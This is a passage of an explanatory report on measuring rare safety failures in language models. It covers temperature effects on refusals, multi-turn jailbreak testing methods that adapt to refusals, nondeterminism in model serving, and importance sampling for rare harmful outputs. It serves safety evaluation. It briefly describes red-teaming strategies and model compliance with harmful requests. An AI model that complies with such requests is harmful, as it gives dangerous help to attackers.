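| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
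| 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

A higher temperature generally made the answers less consistent, but it didn't make the models more compliant overall. Full compliance was rarest at T = 1, where it made up 3.0% of answers. Larsen suggests that the models may have been too incoherent at that temperature to help with the request.

Many of these changes were also fairly mild. On average, 24.9% of prompts received more than one label, but this falls to 11.4% if partial help counts as a refusal. The 112 requests about copyrighted material were by far the least stable, with 89% below Larsen's threshold for consistency, while none of the 15 prompts about self-harm fell below it. The results show that refusals can be random, but not that the most dangerous requests are as likely to get through as others.

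Some of the variation came from the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was sampling at a temperature of 1. At T = 0, Qwen 2.5 gave identical answers with all five seeds to 154 prompts, but the judge labeled the identical answers inconsistently for nine of those prompts. The judge therefore caused at least nine of the model's 81 apparent changes at T = 0. An inconsistent judge can record false failures as well as miss real ones, so a few recorded failures among thousands of clean runs may not be real.

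Larsen also asked how many answers a tester needs. For Llama 3.1 8B, the label of a single answer matched the most common of the 20 labels 92.5% of the time, and the most common label among three answers matched it 95% of the time. Larsen therefore recommends at least three answers per prompt, and more at high temperatures.

That advice is for finding a model's usual response, not a rare failure. In 20 answers to one request for a copyrighted passage, the model refused ten times, complied partially seven times and complied fully three times. More samples would make a tester more confident that "refuse" is the most common label, even though the model complied fully 15% of the time. At that rate, a tester who sampled only three answers would see no full compliance about 61% of the time.

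Five answers at one temperature are weak evidence that a rare failure is absent. If a model refuses a prompt with all five seeds at T = 1, its true compliance rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence.

In 454 combinations of prompt and model, the model complied at least once. Larsen estimates that an attacker would typically need only two attempts to succeed on one of these. That estimate is too low for other prompts, just as 170 reruns was too low for flaky Python tests, because both samples include only cases in which a failure had already been seen. A prompt with a 1% compliance rate would have produced no full compliance in 20 answers about 82% of the time, so it would usually have been left out.

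### Does greedy decoding hide the risk?

*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that testing a model only at temperature 0 creates an illusion of safety. Suppose a sampled answer to some prompt has a 1% chance of being harmful, but the most likely answer is safe. A test at temperature 0 detects no risk, but an attacker who samples 16 independent answers has about a 15% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

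The mathematics is right, and it is enough to show that not seeing a behaviour in greedy runs can't establish that it is absent at other temperatures. More greedy runs don't help, because they keep returning much the same answer.

Joshi and colleagues also make the stronger claim that the illusion grows as models become more capable. They compare one greedy answer with eight sampled answers to each harmful prompt, and count the eight as a failure if any is harmful. The table gives their figures for five of the seven models.

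| Model | Harmful greedy answer | Any of eight samples harmful | Difference | Share of risk hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-2 | 60% | 75% | 15 points | 20% |
| Mistral 7B | 30% | 55% | 25 points | 45% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19% | 45% | 26 points | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6% | 32% | 26 points | 81% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 3% | 28% | 25 points | 89% |

It is unclear whether these results are measurements. The text presents them as coming from real models, but the table's caption refers to "our simulations". They are better treated as an illustration unless Joshi and colleagues publish the underlying answers.

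Even if the figures are accurate, they don't support the claim about capability. From Mistral 7B onward, the difference between the two tests stays at about 25 percentage points. The hidden share rises only because Joshi and colleagues divide that difference by a shrinking total. The models that look safest under greedy decoding also look safest with eight samples, so the greedy test ranks the models in this table correctly.

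The comparison also changes two things at once, because the second test uses a higher temperature and samples eight answers per prompt instead of one. For Llama 3.1, greedy decoding gave a safe answer to 94% of prompts, and the eight samples included a harmful answer for about 28% of those. A 4% chance of harm in each sampled answer to those prompts would produce that result. Across all prompts, a single sampled answer would then be harmful about 4% to 10% of the time, compared with 6% for the greedy answer. Most of the 26-point difference could therefore come from the extra answers. A fair test of temperature would compare one greedy answer with one sampled answer.

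Greedy decoding can also exaggerate risk. If a model gives a harmful answer 60% of the time at T = 1 and that answer is its most likely one, a greedy test will record harm every time. In Broadwater's results for GPT-OSS, for example, the failure rate was highest at T = 0.

The sampling in *Stochastic CHAOS* also misses some risk because it uses a top-p of 0.9, which would remove the unsafe token in the two-token example. Joshi and colleagues call a prompt "robustly safe" if the greedy answer and all eight samples are harmless, but eight clean samples are compatible with a failure rate of up to 31%.

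### Limits for whole conversations

A model may give a dangerous answer only after several exchanges. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, therefore treat a whole conversation as one trial and count it as a failure if any of the model's answers contains the harmful information.

They began with 68 harmful goals, 28 involving chemical or biological weapons and 40 involving cybercrime. For each goal, they used other language models to write 100 related but less harmful questions. They then defined four ways of drawing a conversation of five questions:

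1. Pick the questions at random, with a 20% chance of adding a jailbreak (text designed to get around a model's safety training) before each one.
2. Pick questions so that each is similar in meaning to the next.
3. Do the same, but end with a question close to the harmful goal.
4. Move closer to the goal when the model answers, and further away when it refuses.

Wang and colleagues drew 50 conversations in each of these ways for every goal, had GPT-4o judge the answers, and calculated a 95% Clopper-Pearson confidence interval for the failure rate. They drew each conversation afresh from a known distribution, so the independence assumption is much easier to defend than it is for repeated answers to a fixed set of prompts.

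The table shows the median lower and upper limits for the cybercrime goals under two of the four methods.

| Model | Random questions with jailbreaks | Adapting to refusals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nova Premier | 0% to 7.1% | 0% to 7.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8% to 20.5% | 19.5% to 46.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.6% to 31.4% | 31.8% to 60.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.1% to 93.5% | 54.3% to 81.3% |

The lower limits are the more useful result. Fifty conversations were enough to show that DeepSeek-R1 failed most of the time under either method. For Nova Premier, the median result was no failures in 50 conversations, which still allows a failure rate of up to 7.1%. (The one-sided limit would be 5.8%.)

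Each limit applies only to conversations drawn by the method that produced it. For gpt-oss-120b, the two intervals in the table don't overlap. A tester who used only random questions would have reported a failure rate of at most 31.4%, but an attacker who adapted to refusals would typically succeed more often. DeepSeek-R1 shows the opposite pattern, so a tester can't choose a method because it found the highest failure rate in another model. None of the four methods reproduces the mix of conversations that real users have. Wang and colleagues' list of default settings doesn't include a sampling temperature.

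Ruling out rarer failures this way would take many conversations. The 68 goals and four methods make 272 combinations per model. To show with 95% confidence that each combination's failure rate is below 0.1%, a tester would need 2,995 conversations without a failure for each combination, or about 815,000 per model, before any correction for setting so many limits at once.

Wang and colleagues chose 50 conversations partly because their intervals narrowed little beyond that point. Broadwater likewise found that estimates became stable after 20 to 50 answers per prompt. Stopping there is reasonable when measuring common failures, but a stable estimate can still miss a rare one. If a failure had a rate of one in a thousand, 50 runs would show no failures 95% of the time, and the estimate would stay at zero throughout.

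Treating the conversation as one trial also avoids the weak guarantee that comes from combining limits on separate turns. If each turn is safe with a probability of at least 99%, whatever came before, the guarantee for 20 turns is only 0.99^20, or about 82%. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) seeks a tighter guarantee by grouping similar states of a conversation and modelling how the model's margin of safety changes from turn to turn. This replaces some of the sampling with assumptions about how conversations behave, and those assumptions need their own evidence.

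### Models that don't let the tester choose

The experiments on temperature mostly used small, openly available models, which researchers can run with any settings. Some newer commercial models don't allow this. Anthropic let users of Claude Sonnet 4.5 set either temperature or top-p, but not both. It then removed both settings, along with top-k, in Claude Opus 4.7, which AWS's *Claude Opus 4.7* page dates to April 2026. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists the same removal for Claude 5 Sonnet, a later model.

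If a tester sends a temperature anyway, the result depends on the route. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to models from many companies, ignores the setting. By contrast, the company behind the coding tool Cursor confirmed a bug in its forum thread *Opus 4.7 not functioning on Bedrock because of Temperature deprecation / 400*. Cursor was still sending a temperature to a model that no longer accepted one.

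A tester is less likely to be misled if a temperature setting returns an error than if it is silently ignored. Someone who used OpenRouter to test Claude 5 Sonnet at T = 0, 0.5 and 1 would be running the same test three times. If the failure rates were similar, they might conclude that temperature made no difference to the model's safety.

If a company fixes the temperature at the same setting for testers and customers, it removes one possible mismatch between them. Until the company changes that setting, the tester's clean runs apply to the temperature customers get, even though neither group knows the value. With an open-weight model, each user can choose a different temperature, so clean runs at one setting cover only the people who use that setting.

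## Measurements of hidden nondeterminism in model serving

Most commercial services sometimes give different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature 0, where the software does no random sampling. This variation comes from how companies run their models, and it can make thousands of runs without a failure little better than a single run as evidence that the failure is absent.

### How other users' traffic changes an answer

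*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by Horace He at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, traces the main cause of nondeterminism in model serving, starting with rounding. Computers store a model's numbers with a limited number of significant digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, if a computer adds 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracts 10^20, the result is 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it first subtracts 10^20 from 10^20 and then adds 0.1, the result is 0.1.

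The order of the additions depends on how many requests the server is handling at once, because servers group requests into batches to keep their graphics processors (GPUs) busy. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which each request needs the sum of four numbers, a, b, c and d. With one request, the GPU may assign a + b to one processing unit and c + d to another, then add the two results. With four requests, each unit can be given a whole request, so it adds that request's four numbers in sequence. Rounding can make the sums from the two methods differ.

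Batch size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment. The content of their requests doesn't affect the tester's answer, but the number of requests changes the rounding in its logits. Horace He showed that a GPU repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gives exactly the same result each time, so the calculation is repeatable as long as the batch stays the same. Many engineers had blamed the variation on the unpredictable order in which parallel units finish their work.

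These rounding differences are tiny and usually leave the top token unchanged. But if the top two tokens are almost tied, they can reverse the order, and the rest of the answer may then differ.

Horace He gave Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. There were 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

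He then switched to batch-invariant kernels. A kernel is a small program that performs one operation on a GPU, and a batch-invariant one adds the numbers for each request in the same order regardless of the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

Greedy decoding picks the token with the highest score, so the two continuations must have been almost tied. The eight "New York City" answers show how often the batch changed which one scored higher (0.8% of the time), not the probability the model gave that answer. If no other token was plausible, sampling at T = 1 would have produced "New York City" nearly half the time. A failure rate measured at T = 0 can therefore depend as much on the server's traffic as on the model.

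### How far a token's probability moves

In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran each exam question 50 times alongside other questions, in batches of 2 to 16, and recorded the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at each step. Their main experiment used four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters on four types of GPU.

For about 90% of the tokens, the probability varied by less than 0.01% over the 50 runs. Most of these tokens had probabilities close to 0 or 1. Tokens with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied much more, and roughly 1% of all recorded tokens varied by as much as five percentage points. The results were similar for every model and GPU, and the variation grew with batch size.

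Nondeterminism can also affect a rare dangerous token, because Fu and colleagues found that the logits varied by similar amounts at every level of probability. Adding δ to a rare token's logit multiplies its probability by about e^δ. A logit change of 0.2 moves a token from 47.5% to 52.5%, and would raise a probability of 1 in 1,000 to about 1.2 in 1,000. The absolute increase is tiny, but the failure rate rises by more than a fifth.

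This error is modest for a tester sampling at T = 1. It is larger at low temperatures because the softmax formula divides every logit by T. At T = 0.2, the same logit change multiplies a rare token's probability by 2.7. Fu and colleagues measured only T = 1 on single GPUs, and larger models that run across several GPUs may vary more.

Even with rounding noise, reruns at T = 0 are not a substitute for sampling. In the earlier two-token example, the unsafe token's logit was 6.9 below the safe token's, so a shift of 0.2 would never make the unsafe token the top one.

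### Refusals that depend on the batch

Some refusals are so close to a tie between refusing and complying that the batch can change the outcome. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) compared answers to the same prompts under different batch conditions at temperature 0. Across three small models, the automatically scored safety label changed in 0.51% of comparisons, while the label on ordinary test questions changed in 0.14%.

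Kadadekar then reviewed 63 of the apparent changes by hand and judged only 17 to be real. Many of the others were refusals in different words. This review lowered the estimated rate to about 0.16%, but that estimate rests on one person's judgment. The rate also counts changes in both directions, so it isn't a failure rate. Across 15 models, the share of safety labels that changed ranged from zero to 2.39% under automatic scoring. There were 159 changes from compliance to refusal and 81 from refusal to compliance.

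Kadadekar also reran 55 of the suspect cases on one server. Of these, 22 changed label again with the standard software, and none did with batch-invariant kernels. This is good evidence that the batch caused those changes, but it doesn't show that batch-invariant kernels make a model safer, because the answer the model gives in every batch could be the harmful one.

### Changes behind a fixed model name

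A provider can also change a model, or the software around it, without changing the model's name. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) looked for such changes by sending the letter "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 endpoints from ten providers. An endpoint is one model as offered by one provider. These endpoints return the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely tokens. The researchers recorded a change only when the average values shifted by much more than their usual fluctuation.

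They found 37 suspected changes, or about one per endpoint every 14 months. If changes come at a steady rate, a month-long test of a typical endpoint has about a 7% chance of spanning one, and the endpoint has a 58% chance of changing within a year after the test.

The observed rate varied from 2.2 changes per endpoint per year at Fireworks to zero at OpenAI, Hyperbolic and DeepSeek. Changes could still occur at those last three, since each was observed for a limited time. The OpenAI endpoints were observed for a combined 6.9 years, so by the rule of three, their true rate could be as high as 0.43 changes per endpoint per year, if the changes are independent.

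All but three of the suspected changes affected open-weight models, whose published weights might lead users to expect stability. The method can't distinguish new weights from new software or hardware, and no provider confirmed a change. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

A 2025 fault in Anthropic's service shows how unevenly such a change can affect users. *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that, from August 5, the service sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer prompts. A change in how it distributed traffic later raised the share to a peak of 16% on August 31. The routing was "sticky", so a user whose request had gone to the wrong server was likely to have later requests sent there too.

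About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of requests on Amazon's Bedrock platform and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI, where a tester could have sent thousands of requests without encountering the fault. Anthropic blamed this fault and two others on bugs, and said that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load (quoted in Willison, 2025). InfoQ (2025) reported that the problems had at first looked like normal variation.

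The software between the user and the model can change too. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes three changes to Claude Code, each affecting a different part of the traffic on its own schedule. The model's weights and Anthropic's API stayed the same, so someone testing through the API would have missed all three changes.

### Cached answers

If a service stores its answer to a prompt and returns it whenever the same prompt arrives, 3,000 reruns count as only one trial. One trial without a failure gives an upper limit of 95% on the failure rate, while 3,000 independent trials without failures give a limit of 0.1%.

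It is hard to know how often this happens. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) studied how consistently models answer repeated questions. They ran open models themselves because commercial services might have undisclosed caches, but they didn't report finding one.

A tester can check for cached answers by looking for long answers that repeat word for word at T = 1. Short repeated answers are weak evidence of caching, because many refusals use the same sentence. Adding a random string to each prompt would probably avoid the cache, but it might also change the failure rate. Many servers also store the intermediate calculations for a prompt, which is less of a problem because the server can still draw a new answer each time.

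### What a bad state does to the bound

Suppose a server is in a bad state 10% of the time, and the model fails in 1% of runs during that state and never otherwise. The overall failure rate is 0.1%. If the server's state is independent from run to run, the chance of 3,000 runs without a failure is 0.999^3,000, or about 5%.

Now suppose the tester works in sessions of 100 runs, and the server stays in one state throughout each session. A session is clean with probability

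0.9 + 0.1 × 0.99^100 = 0.937

The chance that 30 such sessions are all clean is 0.937^30, or 14%. If all 3,000 runs are in one session, the chance that they are all clean is 90%, which is the chance that the server is in its good state.

| Runs per session | Sessions | Chance that 3,000 runs are all clean | Runs needed to reduce that chance to 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3,000 | 5% | 2,995 |
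| 10 | 300 | 5.6% | 3,120 |
| 100 | 30 | 14% | 4,600 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 73% | 29,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 | 90% | 87,000 |

Survey statisticians express this loss as a design effect. For sessions of m runs, it is

1 + (m − 1)r

where r is the correlation between two runs in the same session. Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the number of independent runs that would be equally informative. Kaur's correction for similar benchmark prompts uses the same formula.

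In the example, r is the variance of the failure rate between sessions divided by the variance of a single trial:

r = (0.1 × 0.01² − 0.001²) / (0.001 × 0.999) ≈ 0.009

Even a correlation below 1% can greatly reduce the effective number of runs. With 100 runs per session, the design effect is 1.9, so the 3,000 runs are equivalent to about 1,590 independent runs. With all 3,000 in one session, the design effect is 28, so they are equivalent to only 107, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to 2.8%. The formula is exact for the variance of the number of failures but only approximate for the chance of seeing none. For 30 sessions, it gives a 20% chance of seeing no failures, while the true chance is 14%.

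The tester needs a value for r to use the formula, but can't estimate one from clean runs. Estimating r requires comparing the variance between sessions with the overall variance. If no run fails, both are zero, and the estimate is zero divided by zero. A clean record isn't evidence that r is small, either. At an average failure rate of 0.1%, a clean session of 3,000 runs is 18 times as likely with the bad state as with independent failures.

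The tester could estimate r from something that does vary, such as the refusal rate or answer length. But a server fault that leaves those unchanged might still affect the dangerous behaviour.

It is safer to count each session as one trial. After 30 independent clean sessions, the upper limit on the chance that a session contains any failure is 9.5%. The average failure rate per run can't be higher than that, however strongly the runs within a session are correlated. Because this method assumes nothing about r, its limit is about 95 times as high as the one that treats all 3,000 runs as independent.

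### What deterministic serving costs and covers

Batch-invariant kernels remove one source of correlation, but they are slower. In He's speed test, a smaller model took 26 seconds to generate 1,000 short answers with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved version. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34% for SGLang, an open-source program for serving models.

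The slowdown can be much larger on large models. Zhao and colleagues found that batch-invariant kernels cut the number of tokens a server could produce per second by up to 74%. Their own system processes each prompt separately, then pads every batch to the same size while generating the answers. It produced 15% to 324% more tokens per second than the batch-invariant version. In tests for *LLM-42* (2026), one request that needed a deterministic answer slowed its whole batch by 56%. *LLM-42* suggests that such slowdowns may be why companies mostly use deterministic serving for debugging and verification.

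Testers who run their own servers can turn on deterministic inference. In SGLang, this mode is off by default, according to *Deterministic Inference*. vLLM, another popular serving program, has a similar feature, which its guide, *Batch Invariance*, still labels as beta.

These modes don't work equally well for every model. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) checked whether the logits stayed identical when the server changed the batch, split a prompt into different pieces or reused stored calculations. They also compared tokens the model had generated with the same tokens supplied as part of a prompt. On Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four deterministic setups passed every comparison. On Gemma 3 4B, all four had mismatches in every type of comparison. One vLLM setup matched in 193 of 296 batch comparisons and in none of the 90 that split the prompt differently.

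A mismatch in the logits can change the text, though it doesn't always. *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`* (monishver11) describes a vLLM test that expects identical output when batch invariance is switched on. The test is flaky on one type of GPU.

### Replaying a failure and repeating a success

The main benefit of deterministic serving is that testers can replay a failure. If the 2,871st run of a test produces a dangerous answer on an ordinary server, the tester may never see it again. On a deterministic server, the same prompt, settings and random seed reproduce the answer, so the developer can study what led to it. Even Joshi and colleagues, who argue against deterministic inference, acknowledge this advantage.

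SGLang's deterministic mode uses the seed 42 unless the request specifies another. A tester who sends one prompt 3,000 times at T = 0.7 without setting a seed should therefore get the same answer every time, and the 3,000 runs count as only one trial, as they would if the answer were cached. Setting a different seed for each request gives 3,000 separate draws, and the tester can still replay any of them.

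At T = 0 the model doesn't sample tokens at random. If the server is also truly deterministic, the failure rate for one exact prompt on one exact configuration is either 0 or 1, so a single clean run shows that the failure is absent and the rule of three isn't needed. This conclusion doesn't extend to the same prompt with one word changed.

Repeated runs can't fully establish that a server is deterministic. Taken alone, the 1,000 identical answers that He collected are compatible with a server that gives a different answer up to 0.3% of the time. Qin and colleagues instead built a serving program and used automated proof tools to show that its logits don't depend on the batch or on stored calculations. Their approach, like the randomized scheduler that Burckhardt and colleagues used to find bugs, replaces an assumption about repeated runs with a proof about the software. The proof still assumes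 a fixed configuration and a correct compiler. Zhao and colleagues likewise exclude changes of hardware and software version from their guarantee.

Test results from a deterministic server may not match what customers get from an ordinary one. Kadadekar therefore recommends testing refusals with the batch settings and kernels that the deployed service uses. A developer could use deterministic serving to investigate failures and the ordinary service to estimate how common they are.

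### Spreading the runs

The easiest improvement is to spread the same number of runs over more sessions. In the bad-state example, 300 sessions of ten runs are almost as informative as 3,000 independent runs. The sessions should start at random times over several days or weeks, because a test that always runs at night would cover only nighttime traffic. A tester with many prompts can send a few copies of each in every session instead of finishing one prompt before starting the next.

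Opening new connections, and using separate accounts where the provider allows them, reduces the risk that sticky routing sends every request to the same server. If customers reach the model through several platforms, the tester needs sessions on each. For example, clean runs on Vertex AI in August 2025 would have been weak evidence that Claude Code was unaffected.

Each run should have its own seed, if the service accepts one, and a record of the time, platform, model version and settings. Joshi and colleagues note that OpenAI also returns a "system fingerprint" to help users track changes to its systems. If a failure appears, the tester can use these records to check whether the failing runs have something in common, though the records won't reveal every cause.

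The tester can also watch for changes to the model by adding Chauvin and colleagues' one-letter prompt to every session. If the probabilities returned for that prompt shift during a test, the runs before and after may come from different systems, and the tester should calculate a separate limit for each period. Sending the prompt every hour would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, but only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter returned the necessary probabilities.

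A report should give the number of sessions as well as the number of runs, because 3,000 clean runs could mean 3,000 chances to reach a bad server or only one. Even well-spread runs cover only the states that occur during the test. A test of Claude Sonnet 4 that ended on August 4, 2025 could not have detected the routing fault that began the next day.

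## Methods that raise the failure rate or extrapolate to it

Spreading runs over many sessions brings them closer to independence, but ruling out a failure rate of one in a million still takes about three million runs without a failure. Testers have tried to reduce that number by making the failure more common, counting a more common related event, or measuring common failures and extrapolating to rare ones. These methods need fewer runs than plain repetition because they rely on extra assumptions about how the failure happens.

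### Counting near misses

The Linux kernel has a mechanism called RCU that lets some threads read data while another thread replaces it. The kernel must keep the old data until every thread that could be reading it has finished. McKenney describes a bug that broke this rule about once every 100 hours of stress testing. At that rate, testers would have needed about 460 hours without a failure to be 99% confident that a fix had made any difference.

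The stress test recorded an error only if a reader kept running throughout the kernel's waiting period and two extra delays, one before it and one after. By luck, the test also counted readers that outlasted the waiting period alone. These near misses happened about once an hour, or 100 times as often as the errors, so 4.6 hours without one gave the same confidence. McKenney found the cause of the bug in less than a week and tested the fix in less than a day, instead of spending months.

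The hundredfold reduction in testing time depends on how often near misses become errors. Every error includes a near miss, so errors can't be more common than near misses. After 300 hours without a near miss, the 95% upper limit on both is one per 100 hours. But 300 hours without an error would have given the same limit on errors. To claim that errors happen less than once in 10,000 hours, the tester has to assume that only one near miss in 100 still becomes an error after the fix. A fix that removed the short overruns and left the long ones would make that assumption false.

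### Inserting delays

McKenney also suggests adding delays near suspect code to bring out timing bugs. Rahman, Massey and colleagues automated this for Java tests with a tool called FlakeRake (*Automatically Reproducing Timing-Dependent Flaky-Test Failures*, 2024). The tool finds every line in a flaky test that calls a timing-related function, such as one that reads the clock. It then reruns the test with pauses of up to five seconds at those lines, and repeatedly halves the set of pauses to find a small set that still makes the test fail.

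One of the tests checks that a program sends an email when it logs an error, and allows five seconds for the email to arrive. The test failed once in 10,000 runs of its suite and never in 10,000 runs on its own. Adding a pause just before the program sends the email made the test fail every time.

Rahman and colleagues tried to reproduce 1,167 known failures. FlakeRake, which adds pauses to test runs, reproduced 136, compared with 115 for 10,000 reruns of each test alone and 127 for 10,000 reruns of each suite. It made a bigger difference to how often the failures appeared. With the pauses, 93 of them occurred in more than 99% of runs, while plain reruns didn't reproduce any failure more than half the time.

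A developer who fixes one of those 93 can therefore check the fix in a run or two, but only against that pause. For example, if the email test's time limit is raised to ten seconds, the test will pass with a five-second pause but still fail whenever an email takes eleven seconds.

A test that passes with every pause may still fail for other reasons. Plain reruns reproduced 111 known failures that FlakeRake missed. Many of the failures that nobody could reproduce came from network or disk faults, which pauses don't imitate. FlakeRake also provoked 481 failures that never appeared in plain runs, some of which may need a delay that never happens in practice. It finds possible failures but doesn't measure how common they are, so it can't support the kind of guarantee that the randomized scheduler's known probabilities do.

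### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes a failure more common and then corrects for the change. The tester draws answers from an altered model that fails more often. Each harmful answer gets a weight equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If P is the original model, Q is the altered one, and h(x) is 1 for a harmful answer x and 0 otherwise, the estimated failure rate from n answers is

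(1/n) × Σ h(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ) / Q(xᵢ)

Suppose a model gives a particular harmful answer one time in 10,000, and the altered model gives it one time in ten. Each harmful answer then has a weight of 0.0001/0.1, or 0.001. In 1,000 answers from the altered model, the tester should see about 100 harmful ones, so the estimated rate for the original model is 100 × 0.001/1,000, or one in 10,000. The standard error is about 9% of the estimate. Plain sampling would need about 1.1 million answers for the same precision.

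Now suppose the original model also gives a second harmful answer one time in 1,000, and the alteration happens to reduce this to one in a million. The true failure rate is 0.11%, but a sample of 1,000 altered answers has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of including the second harmful answer. Otherwise, the tester will report a rate of about 0.01%, eleven times too low, again with a standard error of about 9%.

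In the one remaining attempt, the second answer has a weight of 1,000 and raises the estimate to about 100%. The average over all attempts is correct, so statisticians call the method unbiased, but a correct average doesn't help a tester who makes one attempt. If the altered model can't produce the second answer at all, even the average is wrong.

A common safeguard is to draw part of the sample from the original model. If that part is 10%, no weight can be more than 10, which limits how much a single answer can distort the estimate. The tester would still miss the second harmful answer about 90% of the time, because only about 100 of the 1,000 answers would come from the original model.

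Angell and colleagues tested importance sampling on 313 harmful requests. They altered each model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, then compared the resulting estimates with 10,000 answers to each request from the unaltered model. Unaltered, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful greedy answer to only 1.6% of the requests, but when sampled 10,000 times per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Importance sampling produced similar estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and could estimate a rate near one in 10,000 from 500 answers.

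That comparison left out every request for which all 10,000 plain answers were harmless, so it didn't test the method on the rarest failures. For one request, the estimated failure rate for Qwen 2.5 7B was zero, most likely because the altered model gave no harmful answers to it. For a reworded version of the same request, the estimate was 14%. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so outside testers can't use it on most commercial models.

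### Five-nines reliability

Importance sampling saves the most trials when failures are concentrated in a few kinds of cases. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* ("five nines" means 99.999% reliability, or one failure in 100,000), Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) changed the mix of questions rather than the model. They made about 100,000 versions of each of nine school maths problems by changing the names and numbers. In a problem about juggling, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures came from versions in which two-sevenths of the golf balls were blue.

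Kim and colleagues sampled in ten rounds, starting with every version equally likely. After each round, they raised the probability of the names and numbers that had appeared in failures. They then used weights to recover the failure rate for the original mix. As a safeguard, they kept between 10% and 50% of that mix in the final sample.

The largest saving was 156-fold, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one problem, when the model answered each question 16 times and a trial failed unless the majority answer was correct. With four answers per question, the saving on the same problem was about 6%. Voting removes occasional slips, which can happen on any version, and leaves the errors the model makes consistently. Most of the other savings were less than 17-fold, and some were close to zero.

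The method needs a failure to start. If a round contains none, the probabilities don't change and the tester is still doing plain sampling. Some combinations of model and problem produced no failures in a million samples. For those, Kim and colleagues reported the ordinary binomial limit of 0.00053%, which meets the five-nines standard but comes from counting clean runs.

Kim and colleagues also checked that their 99% confidence intervals contained the true rate about 99% of the time. They found the true rate by drawing a billion plain samples from a store of answers they had already collected. A tester who uses importance sampling because plain sampling would take too many samples can't make that check.

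### When the search finds nothing

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) was an early statement of the general problem. Wu and Hilton studied how to estimate the chance that a random input produces a certain output when that output is too rare to appear in a sample of practical size. Their models were small enough to run 4.3 billion times, which gave them reference rates to check the estimates against. They chose outputs with rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and gave each estimation method about 65,000 runs.

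Importance sampling was more accurate, but it has to find at least one input that triggers the output. When no search finds one, Wu and Hilton tried extrapolating from the model's internal activity. One method splits the activity recorded for each input into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs as if the two parts were independent. This turns 65,000 inputs into about 4.3 billion artificial combinations, some of which may lead to the rare output even if no real input did.

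Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest outputs. The recombination method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, because the two parts are not independent. Overestimating is the safer mistake here, but the method doesn't guarantee that its errors will be overestimates. In Butler and Finelli's voting-program example, a false assumption of independence made the system look far safer than it was.

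### Approaching a failure in stages

Testers can also use near misses to reach a rare failure. The tester scores each answer by how close it comes to the failure, keeps the closest tenth, and generates new cases similar to those. Repeating this moves the sample toward the failure. The failure's estimated probability is the product of the shares kept at each stage and the share of the final sample that fails. If three stages each keep a tenth, and a fifth of the final sample fails, the estimated rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or one in 5,000. With 200 cases in each of the four samples, this takes 800 trials, whereas a tester would need about 15,000 plain trials for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such failure.

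Because this approach needs only a model's answers, *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* applies it to commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The paper measures excessively long answers, for which length is an obvious score. Its prompts are strings of tokens generated from random numbers, and it presents the results as a common basis for comparing models, not as estimates of how often real users would see the behaviour.

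In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) used a related method to find unusually hard-to-read text from a small model trained on children's stories. They cut a story short, had the model write a new ending, and kept or rejected the new version by a rule that favoured harder text. They repeated this with an increasingly strong preference for harder text, then reweighted the stories to recover their original probabilities.

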